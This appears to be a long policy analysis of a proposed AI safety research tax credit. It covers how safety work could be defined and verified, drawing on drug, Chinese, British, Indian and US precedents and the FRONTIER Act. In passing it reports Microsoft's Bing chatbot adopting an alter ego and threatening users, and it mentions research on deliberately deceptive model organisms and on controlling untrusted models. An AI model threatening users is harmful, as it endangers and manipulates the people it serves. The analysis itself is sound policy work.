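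A fuel tax makes clean research more attractive and dirty research less so, whereas a tax credit does only the first. The nearest AI equivalent of a fuel tax would be a charge on risk or stricter liability for harm.

### How far AI labs resemble drug companies

The evidence supports a weaker version of Arbel's claim that the orphan drug credit changed where rich companies spent their next dollar. The Orphan Drug Act did lead companies to run more trials for rare diseases, and at least some of those companies had plenty of money. But it is less clear that rich companies accounted for most of the increase. Yang cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the credit came to only 0.3% of research spending from 1990 to 1994, and that small and biotechnology companies may have received a disproportionate share.

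The British results are harder still to apply to frontier labs, because they come from companies with about €86 million in assets and the effect was greatest where money was short. Anthropic had more than a thousand times that amount in cash in June 2026. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter but has been able to raise the money to cover its losses, so it is unlikely to leave good safety projects undone for lack of $10 million. Small companies that test other companies' models or build monitoring tools are much more like the British ones. If a safety credit works as the British credit did, it will probably have the most effect on these companies, provided that they can claim it in cash.

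Competition also affects drug companies and frontier AI labs differently. Gamba and colleagues found more than one approved treatment for only 6% of rare diseases over more than 30 years, so a drug company that takes one on can expect to have the market to itself. Running a trial for a rare disease doesn't help rivals overtake the company in other markets, except by using up some of its budget. A frontier lab that gives chips to a safety experiment has fewer for its next model. A credit covers a quarter of the experiment's price, but not what the lab loses if it falls behind as a result.

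The greatest difference is that an orphan drug gives a company a product to sell. The drug has a patent or seven years of exclusive sales, and insurers will often pay a very high price for it. Most safety research has no buyer, and the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require labs to publish their findings, which is sensible policy but the opposite of exclusivity. A safety credit would therefore copy the part of the Orphan Drug Act that reduced costs but not the part that protected income. Adding market exclusivity would be a poor solution, since society would lose if other labs couldn't use a good safety method.

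Work that makes a chatbot more reliable or harder to hack is like a drug for a disease with 150,000 patients. Customers will pay for some of it, so a tax credit may be enough to persuade a lab to do it. Research on dangers that may appear only in later systems is like a drug for a disease with 500 patients. If it costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to the lab, a 25% credit leaves the lab $6.5 million short. The credit therefore does least for the research that most needs a subsidy. Grants suit that research better because they can pay the whole cost.

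Some of the differences favour a credit for AI. A safety experiment can take weeks, whereas a drug can take a decade to reach patients. Labs already employ safety researchers, and the British companies that responded were mostly ones already doing research. Labs may also have safety projects that researchers proposed and managers turned down, much like drugs left on the shelf. If so, the response to a credit would be quick but might fade after a few years.

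The possible gain is still worth having. If a credit raised safety's share of Anthropic's research compute by 68%, the share would go from about 6% to about 10%. A 68% increase is optimistic for a 25% credit, because the Orphan Drug Act paid twice that rate and also offered exclusive sales. Even a 10% share would be less than a third of the target that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed.

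### A study that could settle it

The British method cannot work for frontier developers because there are too few of them for a statistical test to separate the effect of a credit from everything else that happened to them that year. The return of full research deductions in 2025 provides little evidence either, because it applied equally to safety and capability research at a time when labs were increasing both for many other reasons.

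Yin's method is more promising because Yin compared diseases rather than companies, and each lab works on dozens of research topics at once. Before a credit began, an outside panel could write a fixed list of, say, 60 safety topics and briefly define each. Research on 30 of them, chosen by lottery, would earn the credit in the first four years, and the others would follow later. Labs that wanted the credit would have to record the computing and staff time they spent on all 60 topics and on capability research, starting a year before the first payment.

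If the credit worked, research on the chosen topics would grow faster than research on other topics, and records on the other topics would show where the extra work came from. Yin could estimate how much was substitution when trials for a disease fell while trials for its subgroups rose, and the same comparison would work here. If the rise in the chosen topics matched a fall in neighbouring safety topics, labs would have shuffled or renamed safety work. If capability research fell instead, the credit would have done what Arbel hopes. If research on all topics rose at the same rate, the Treasury would have paid for growth that would have happened without the credit.

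Reviewers who did not know which topics earned the credit would need to classify a sample of the projects, because labs would otherwise have an incentive to label borderline work as eligible. The study would also need to run for at least the full four years, because the Orphan Drug Act would have looked far more effective on three years of data than it turned out to be.

Labs and researchers would lobby over the list of topics, and it would seem perverse to decide by lottery whether to subsidise research on, for example, loss of control. But the lottery only decides which topics are subsidised first, and without it nobody could rule out that labs were already going to expand research on the chosen topics. A cheaper start would be to collect the figures before deciding whether to offer a credit. Anthropic's published share covers a single week, and a baseline would need at least a year of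 figures from every lab that might claim the credit.

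## Can safety research be told apart from capability research?

Any scheme that pays more for safety research needs a rule for what counts, and nobody has written a good one. The ordinary research credit is easier to administer, because a tax officer only has to decide whether a company was experimenting to solve a technical problem, and a frontier lab nearly always is. Under a safety credit, the officer would have to decide whether the work was safety or capability research, and one experiment can be both. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, write that there is "no clear boundary" between the two.

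Congress can correct a badly chosen credit rate the following year, but a definition loose enough to include most capability research would turn the credit into a second general research subsidy.

### Three kinds of work that serve both purposes

When a model is trained on human feedback, raters mark down answers that explain how to commit a crime as well as answers that misunderstand the question. A single training run therefore makes the model both safer and more useful, and its cost cannot be divided between safety and capability.

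Interpretability research can serve both safety and capability work. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 study that located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a language model and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. An inspector could use such a method to look for hidden goals, and an engineer could use it to find out why a model fails at a task and then design a better model.

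Security hardening makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. This can stop a criminal from getting help with a weapon. It also protects the company's reputation, as Microsoft learned in 2023 when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Hardening sometimes lowers a model's best performance by making it more cautious, but companies may accept that loss because they can sell a more reliable model for riskier uses such as surgery or driving.

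### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A lawmaker might try to avoid these arguments by funding any research that raises a model's score on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores measure something other than general ability.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers combined the results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test results on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation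 of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
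| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around a model's rules | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 12 capability tests matched one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table track general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability and computing power. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting higher scores on such benchmarks as progress on safety, when a lab could raise those scores by training a larger model.

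Whether a test measures safety or capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so it also rewards being right more often. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A tax rule based on the Brier score would reward the second model for better calibration even though it is only more accurate.

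A high correlation between safety and capability scores across models does not prove that a particular method is capability research. If researchers apply a new method to one model and its truthfulness score rises, the model's size cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on a fixed model would help, but say that researchers have often ignored such norms. A tax authority could enforce this rule by refusing claims that break it. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks, so their results do not settle that case.

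The findings are still useful for deciding what to subsidise. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will probably fix it without a subsidy. But the risk from models' knowledge of weapons grows with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon designs that were beyond the older model.

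Later studies have made safety scores look even less suitable for deciding who gets public money. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety tests with the same label did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since a word like "safety" can cover several separate qualities, but a lab could choose whichever test favoured it.

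*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The link with capability also depended on the scoring method. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but for accuracy on safe records alone the correlation was only 0.16. The latter correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so conclusions drawn from a handful of frontier systems may not hold.

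Safety and capability are different, however. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary findings from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. Funders therefore have distinct safety work to pay for, even though a benchmark score is a poor way to identify it.

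### What companies already research

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them into 11 areas. They also considered whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Area | Papers | Main commercial reasons for or against |
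|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | helps with model design and recruitment |
| Robustness, including security hardening | 10 | opens higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | satisfies regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | limits could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | reduces false answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | little benefit for years |
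| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | little benefit, possible bad publicity |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | useful, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | could allow wider use |

Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for all four. If spending under a credit for all safety research followed the same pattern, about 39 cents of every dollar would go to human feedback and one cent to model organisms. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to find out whether safety training removes it. Companies have reason to avoid this work because evidence of danger could lead to new rules or be used against them in court.

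The number of published papers is only a rough guide to spending. Companies have good reason to keep security research secret, so it is probably less neglected than a count of ten papers suggests. The search also missed some of DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems, for example when the first author worked elsewhere.

Companies' safety work has also changed since 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on controlling untrusted models, and OpenAI's new safety monitoring fits that forecast. They expected less change in work on model organisms, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start). Those three areas are sensible candidates for a subsidy, but neglect alone doesn't justify one, because a neglected idea may be unpromising.

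A broad area can also contain both kinds of work. For example, one area includes ordinary human feedback, which pays for itself quickly, and the still speculative method of debate, in which two copies of a model argue so that a person can judge questions too hard to answer alone. Eligible work would therefore have to be defined more narrowly than these 11 headings.

### How Chinese companies relabelled their costs

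From 2008, China's ordinary corporate tax rate was 25%, but a qualifying company paid 15% if its research spending reached 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium ones or 6% for small ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to estimate how much of the resulting increase in reported research spending was real.

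Suppose a medium company has sales of 100 million yuan, taxable profit of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million. If it reports 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, it reaches the 4% of sales needed for the tax cut and saves a million yuan. Many companies reported research spending at or just above their threshold, and large ones reported 25% more in 2011 than they would have without the tax cut.

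Chinese accounting rules made some of the relabelling visible because companies report research as part of administrative expenses, alongside general management costs. When Chen and colleagues subtracted research, the remaining administrative costs dropped sharply as a share of sales at exactly the point where companies qualified for the tax cut. A company has no reason to need fewer managers because its research has just reached 4% of sales, so the drop suggests that companies had relabelled some management costs as research. The researchers also looked for relabelling of other expenses and changes in the timing of sales, and found no evidence of either. Invoices held by the tax authority made it hard to invent costs.

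They then built a model in which companies could do more real research, relabel other spending as research, or both, and fitted it to these patterns. In the fitted model, 24.2% of reported research was relabelled, and the rest made companies more productive. If the same share of spending claimed under a 25% safety credit were relabelled, the Treasury would pay 33 cents for each dollar of real safety research.

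The Chinese method would not work on an AI lab. If a lab relabelled capability research as safety research, its accounts would show safety spending rising and capability spending falling by the same amount. The accounts would look the same if the lab had actually shifted its research towards safety, as supporters of the credit want. Someone would have to look at the projects to tell which had happened.

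Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is easy, because fewer companies claim and officials can check each one more closely. There are only a few frontier developers, so officials could check each claim for an AI credit closely under any formula.

### What Britain found when it checked

HMRC, the British tax authority, once estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6% of its research tax relief for 2020–21. It raised that estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, after examining a random sample of smaller companies' claims in detail, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

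HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts the following year's figure at 17.6% overall and 25.8% for the smaller companies' scheme. About half of smaller companies' claims were at least partly wrong, and 30% entirely wrong. Some came from businesses such as restaurants and care homes, often after an agent offered to file a claim in return for a share of the money.

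HMRC then tightened the rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to describe their projects, name a responsible officer and identify any adviser. HMRC also stopped most payments from going through agents, and it increased its compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500. In 2023–24 it checked 17% of claims, and 77% of the checks led to a correction.

| Year | Estimated error and fraud, as a share of relief |
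|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% (projection) |

The figure for 2022–23 comes from the NAO, which audits government spending, and the later ones come from HMRC. HMRC has revised its early estimates downwards, so the exact year-to-year changes are uncertain, but error and fraud fell by more than half. They still cost £493 million in 2023–24, and the NAO qualified HMRC's accounts again in 2026, partly for this reason.

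These figures include honest mistakes as well as relabelling, and they vary greatly by company size. HMRC projects a rate of only 1.3% for large businesses, which would include frontier labs, but that rate is less certain because the random checks excluded large businesses. More importantly, a restaurant's claim fails once an inspector sees that it does no research. A lab that claimed ordinary model training as safety work could show the inspector real researchers, experiments and computing bills.

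### Four ways to write the rule

Congress could list eligible activities, require a safety purpose, exclude work that raises capability, or require publication. The table applies each rule to the three kinds of work.

| | Human feedback | Interpretability | Security hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of activities | qualifies as alignment | qualifies as transparency | qualifies as security |
| Purpose test | depends on how the lab describes the project | usually qualifies | usually qualifies |
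| Exclusion of work that raises capability | depends on the test of capability | qualifies, since any gain comes later | usually qualifies |
| Publication duty | may deter labs from claiming for their best methods | few obstacles | publication could help attackers |

A list of qualifying research is the easiest rule to apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses one in its proposal, and all three kinds of work fit it. The entry for alignment covers "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values", which describes nearly all training on human feedback. A narrower list could include debate and exclude routine feedback training. Labs would then describe projects to fit the entries, much as drug companies defined rare subgroups of common diseases under the Orphan Drug Act. The list would also need regular updates as companies took up work that had been neglected.

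A purpose test has a precedent in the British rules for R&D tax relief. BDO's *Research & Development (R&D) tax reliefs* explains that a project must try to advance science or technology by resolving an uncertainty. A safety version could require a plan, written before the work starts, that names a serious harm and explains how the project might reduce it. Dated plans would make it hard to relabel old work. They would help less with research that advances both safety and capabilities, because a lab could honestly write that its feedback training will reduce harmful answers. Ren and colleagues observe that work from safety teams tends to count as safety research by default, so inspectors would also have to ignore who did the research.

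A rule that excludes work that raises capability comes closest to what Ren and colleagues recommend. The lab would run a fixed set of capability tests on the same model before and after applying the method, and lose the credit if the scores rose by more than a set amount. Training on human feedback may barely change a model's scores in mathematics or science while making people like its answers much more, so the lab could keep the credit if the tests measured knowledge but lose it if they measured user preference.

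This exclusion would also reject some good safety research, because a method that stops a model from giving false answers will often make it more accurate. Hardening could easily avoid exclusion even though customers already pay for it. Eyal and Arbel contrast testing and alignment with "pure capability enhancements", which leaves open how to treat work that combines the two.

A publication duty removes much of the most commercial work without requiring an official to judge it. Suppose a feedback method costs $10 million to develop, so a 25% credit is worth $2.5 million. A lab that values secrecy at $8 million will not claim the credit, while a lab that values it at only $1 million will claim and publish. The duty suits interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues consider relatively safe to publish, but it suits hardening badly because a paper that explains a defence may help people get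 around it. Labs could also use the redactions that ARI would allow to hide whatever was commercially valuable.

The most workable approach probably combines a short list of neglected topics, a plan filed in advance and a duty to publish. It would exclude most routine feedback training and security work, which companies have the most reason to fund anyway. It would also exclude some useful research, which Congress would have to accept to get a credit that officials could check.

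### Would labs cheat for a modest subsidy?

Arbel writes in AI Frontiers that the most serious objection to the credit is the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work. He replies that labs already have every incentive to invest in capability, that elaborate schemes would be irrational for such a modest subsidy, and that being exposed would harm labs' reputations. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose that companies attest to their claims and undergo audits.

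The figures support part of this argument. If Anthropic had moved one percentage point of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 from capability to safety, a 25% credit would have given it about $15 million. That is 0.25% of its compute bill for the period, which is hardly worth risking a scandal. Arbel is also right that the money would do little to help a lab build more capable models faster.

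But the Chinese companies only had to put ordinary costs under a different heading, and an AI lab would have more room to do this because so much of its work serves both safety and capability research. Its tax department would only have to resolve each doubtful case in the company's favour, which is normal practice and might never cause a scandal.

Arbel suggests prestige as a second defence, including a public safety leaderboard, and writes that a lab cannot consistently fake the achievement needed to lead it. The results of Ren and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because on many existing safety benchmarks a lab could move up by training a more capable model, without faking anything.

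Labs produced their current safety figures when no money depended on them. Anthropic's 6% excludes work that served safety and capability equally, but under a tax credit the company would gain 25 cents for every dollar of that work it counted as safety.

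## Who should verify the work, and can verifiers be trusted?

A lab that claims a safety credit should not make the final decision on what qualifies. An accountant can confirm that the lab paid the researchers and used the chips, but another researcher should judge what they were working on. The possible verifiers are the tax office, a government science agency, licensed private auditors and expert peer reviewers.

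### The tax office alone

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the Treasury and the IRS do all the verification. The IRS can demand records, question staff and impose penalties, and it already has labs' payroll data. However, it probably has few people who could tell an experiment on deception from an ordinary training run. The US tax credit for carbon capture went wrong at a much simpler step than judging technical work.

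That credit pays companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and store. Gas can leak back out, so the rules for underground storage require a monitoring plan for each site, approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company must also account to the EPA every year for the gas it has put in the ground, according to *Treasury Expands and Extends Section 45Q Subpart RR Safe Harbor*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

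In 2020 TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reviewed the claims for 2010 to 2019. Ten of the 672 taxpayers that reported storing carbon dioxide accounted for 99.9% of the money, or just over $1 billion. Only three of the ten had an approved plan by the time of the review. The ten had claimed $894 million, or 87% of their total, without an approved plan in place. The IRS had already acted against four of them and disallowed about 60% of the improper credits, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRC 45Q Credit Under IRS Scrutiny* (2020), which left roughly $360 million that it had not disallowed.

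A missing plan means that nobody had approved a way to find out whether gas escaped, but it doesn't prove that any did. Checking for plans required no knowledge of geology, since one official could have compared ten names with the EPA's list of approved plans. An AI safety credit would also have only a few large claimants, so the IRS could refuse any claim filed without a certificate.

Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the IRS relies on reports to the EPA rather than measuring stored carbon itself, and the EPA has proposed to end that reporting programme. In August 2026 the IRS responded with a notice that lets companies keep claiming the carbon capture credit if an independent engineer or geologist certifies the storage. The claimants will presumably hire these private certifiers. Accounting Today's *IRS extends safe harbor for carbon capture tax credit* (2026) reports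 the industry's complaint that the notice does not explain how companies should now get a monitoring plan certified or revised. An AI safety credit that relied on another agency for verification could lose its verifier in the same way.

### Norway, Australia and Italy

Other countries have different bodies judge the research and check the costs. In Norway's SkatteFUNN scheme, a company describes its project to the Research Council of Norway, which decides whether it is research. The company then claims a tax credit of 19% of the project's costs, counting up to NOK 25 million of costs a year (about $2.5 million), and gets cash if it owes too little tax to use the full credit. The company's auditor confirms the costs, and the tax office can check them.

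A Norwegian company therefore learns early whether its project qualifies, and it has little room to redescribe old work later. But the council approves only a description. A project can change direction after approval, and the tax officer who later looks at the invoices may not notice. Norway's cap limits the loss from a wrong approval to NOK 4.75 million per company per year. A frontier lab's safety programme might be dozens of times larger, so a wrong approval would cost much more.

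In Australia, a company does its research, decides for itself whether the work qualifies, and registers it with the industry department within ten months of the end of its financial year. Registration is not approval, and the department later examines the science in only some of the registered projects. The tax office handles questions about costs. A company that wants certainty can ask the department for an advance ruling, which binds the tax office.

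This is cheaper to run than Norway's system, but companies bear the uncertainty. In 2019 Australia's small business ombudsman investigated complaints from firms that had registered, spent the money and then faced demands to repay it years later. A start-up that builds monitoring tools is less likely than a large lab to survive such a demand, yet small companies are the most likely to do more research because of a credit.

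After years of disputes over whether the work in past claims was really research, Italy set up a register of private certifiers, which opened in 2024. To join, a person or firm needs relevant qualifications and experience with at least 15 subsidised projects in the previous three years. A company picks a certifier from the register and pays for the certificate, which can cover work it has done or is planning.

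| | Norway | Australia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the research | Research Council | industry department | private certifier |
| When | before most of the spending | usually after the year ends, for a sample | before or after the spending |
| Who checks the costs | company's auditor, then tax office | tax office | company's auditor, then tax office |
| Who chooses the judge | the state | the state | the company |

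The Italian certificate binds the tax office unless the company misdescribed the work. That gives honest companies the certainty that Australian firms lacked, but it also gives companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The ministry that runs the register can review certificates and remove certifiers, so the system relies on the ministry doing this often enough for certifiers to worry about it.

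### Peer reviewers

A science agency could ask outside researchers to judge the harder cases, as funders do with grant proposals. Peer reviewers know the field, and a panel that reads a plan before the work starts can ask the lab to explain anything vague. Reviewers are poor at checking costs, but that isn't normally their job.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014 the machine learning conference then known as NIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. They disagreed on 43, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other had accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got much the same result. But those committees had to decide which papers were good enough, while a tax panel would only have to decide whether a project was of an eligible type. That should be easier if the law has a short, clear list of topics.

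Finding neutral reviewers may be harder. Many of the people who understand frontier safety research work for a lab, used to work for one, or would like to. Labs would also object to showing unpublished plans to anyone who might join a competitor the next year. A panel could work around this by using researchers from universities and government institutes and barring them from taking jobs at frontier developers for a year or so, but the ban would make reviewers harder to recruit.

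### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required heavily polluting plants to hire outside environmental auditors since 1996. The state recertified each audit team every two years, limited it to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

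Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings differed least from the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

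The study first showed that audits under the old system were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings. In 29% of cases, auditors reported that a plant met the pollution standard when the repeat check showed that it did not, and many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

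Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors under the old rules had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The new rules raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which would close at least half of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

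The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants and found emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no repeat checks could take the money and still misreport, and one who faces repeat checks but needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient. They also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

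The results are a serious warning about any safety credit that lets a lab hire its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client gains from a favourable finding, so the check is not independent. Professional rules and the threat of losing a certificate did not solve this problem in Gujarat.

In the new system, one verifier could repeat another's count of staff hours or computing jobs and expect the same answer. Judgments about whether a project is safety research would be harder to repeat, because two experts can read the same file and disagree in good faith. A single disagreement would therefore prove little. But a verifier that accepted 95% of doubtful projects, when others accepted 60% of a similar mix, would need to explain the difference.

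### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed American plan for private verifiers of AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organizations (IVOs).

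The bill would place more requirements on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. Only companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending would need an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are about five such companies.

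An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

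To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require IVOs to report their funding and review the ties of their staff and leaders. An IVO could lose its licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate controls. In the last case, it could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

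Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any serious restriction in its report. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad report. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed excessive. These rules would improve on METR's voluntary review, from which Anthropic redacted important evidence.

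The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat, except that the bill sets no minimum number and does not require random selection or a different IVO.

### Would developers shop for an easy verifier?

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. Developers would choose which licensed IVO to hire, and King expects competition to reward good verifiers because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, also argues for a competitive market in which verifiers improve their methods and the government removes those whose work fails.

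Competition did not have that effect in Gujarat. Plants wanted auditors who were quick and cheap, and they got auditors who skipped the measurements. King replies in effect that an IVO that does shoddy work will lose its licence, but Gujarat's auditors faced that threat too. An IVO would have more to lose, because it would have only a few clients, each presumably worth millions of dollars, and the government would scrutinise its work more closely. But with so few clients, losing one would also hurt it more.

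The bill sets stricter independence rules for the yearly compliance auditor than for the IVO. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill requires independence in general terms and leaves rules like these to regulations. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how independent the IVOs are. These reports would help Congress notice a problem, though probably only after several rounds of assessments.

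IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take a job in which one mistake could cost billions of dollars. But the immunity removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, so it matters more how IVOs are chosen and paid. The bill could address both by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from fees on developers.

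### Other criticisms, and where the bill stands

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the 25% credit, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would immediately block new state rules on the same subjects, while a market for verifiers will take years to develop. ARI also wants protection for whistleblowers and doubts that developers should be the ones to weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks before releasing it.

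*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* generally welcomes the bill but notes that it provides no money, gives the Under Secretary no fixed term, and grants no power to demand documents when investigating an incident. An earlier draft would have placed CAISI, the government's AI testing body, inside the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it. King notes that a company with little revenue could escape IVO review even if it spent far more than $10 billion. Fathom wants the government to be able to act on a gap in a developer's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

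The fines may also be too small to matter much to the largest developers. The limit for most violations is $1 million a day, or about half a percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue of about $185 million in the third quarter of 2026.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. On 19 November Trahan instead outlined a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, expand independent verification and allow officials to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released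 the full text.

Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill looks very unlikely to pass in the next month, and if it doesn't, she will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and check whether developers comply with their own safeguards.

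### What an IVO would need in order to certify a subsidy

An IVO's report on risk controls could not support a tax claim. A lab that did no safety research all year might earn a good report by keeping its riskiest model unreleased and buying excellent security, while a lab with a large and valuable research programme might get a bad one because it released a model too early. To certify a subsidy, an IVO would have to examine projects and costs, and the FRONTIER Act gives it no rules for examining either.

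Congress would first need to define eligible research. IVOs would then need staff who can audit wages and computing records as well as staff who understand the experiments. They might hire an accounting firm for the audits, since the bill already lets them subcontract parts of an assessment.

The system would also have to cover more companies. The bill requires only the largest developers to use an IVO, but a safety credit should reach small companies that test models or build monitoring tools. Those companies would need a simpler and cheaper check.

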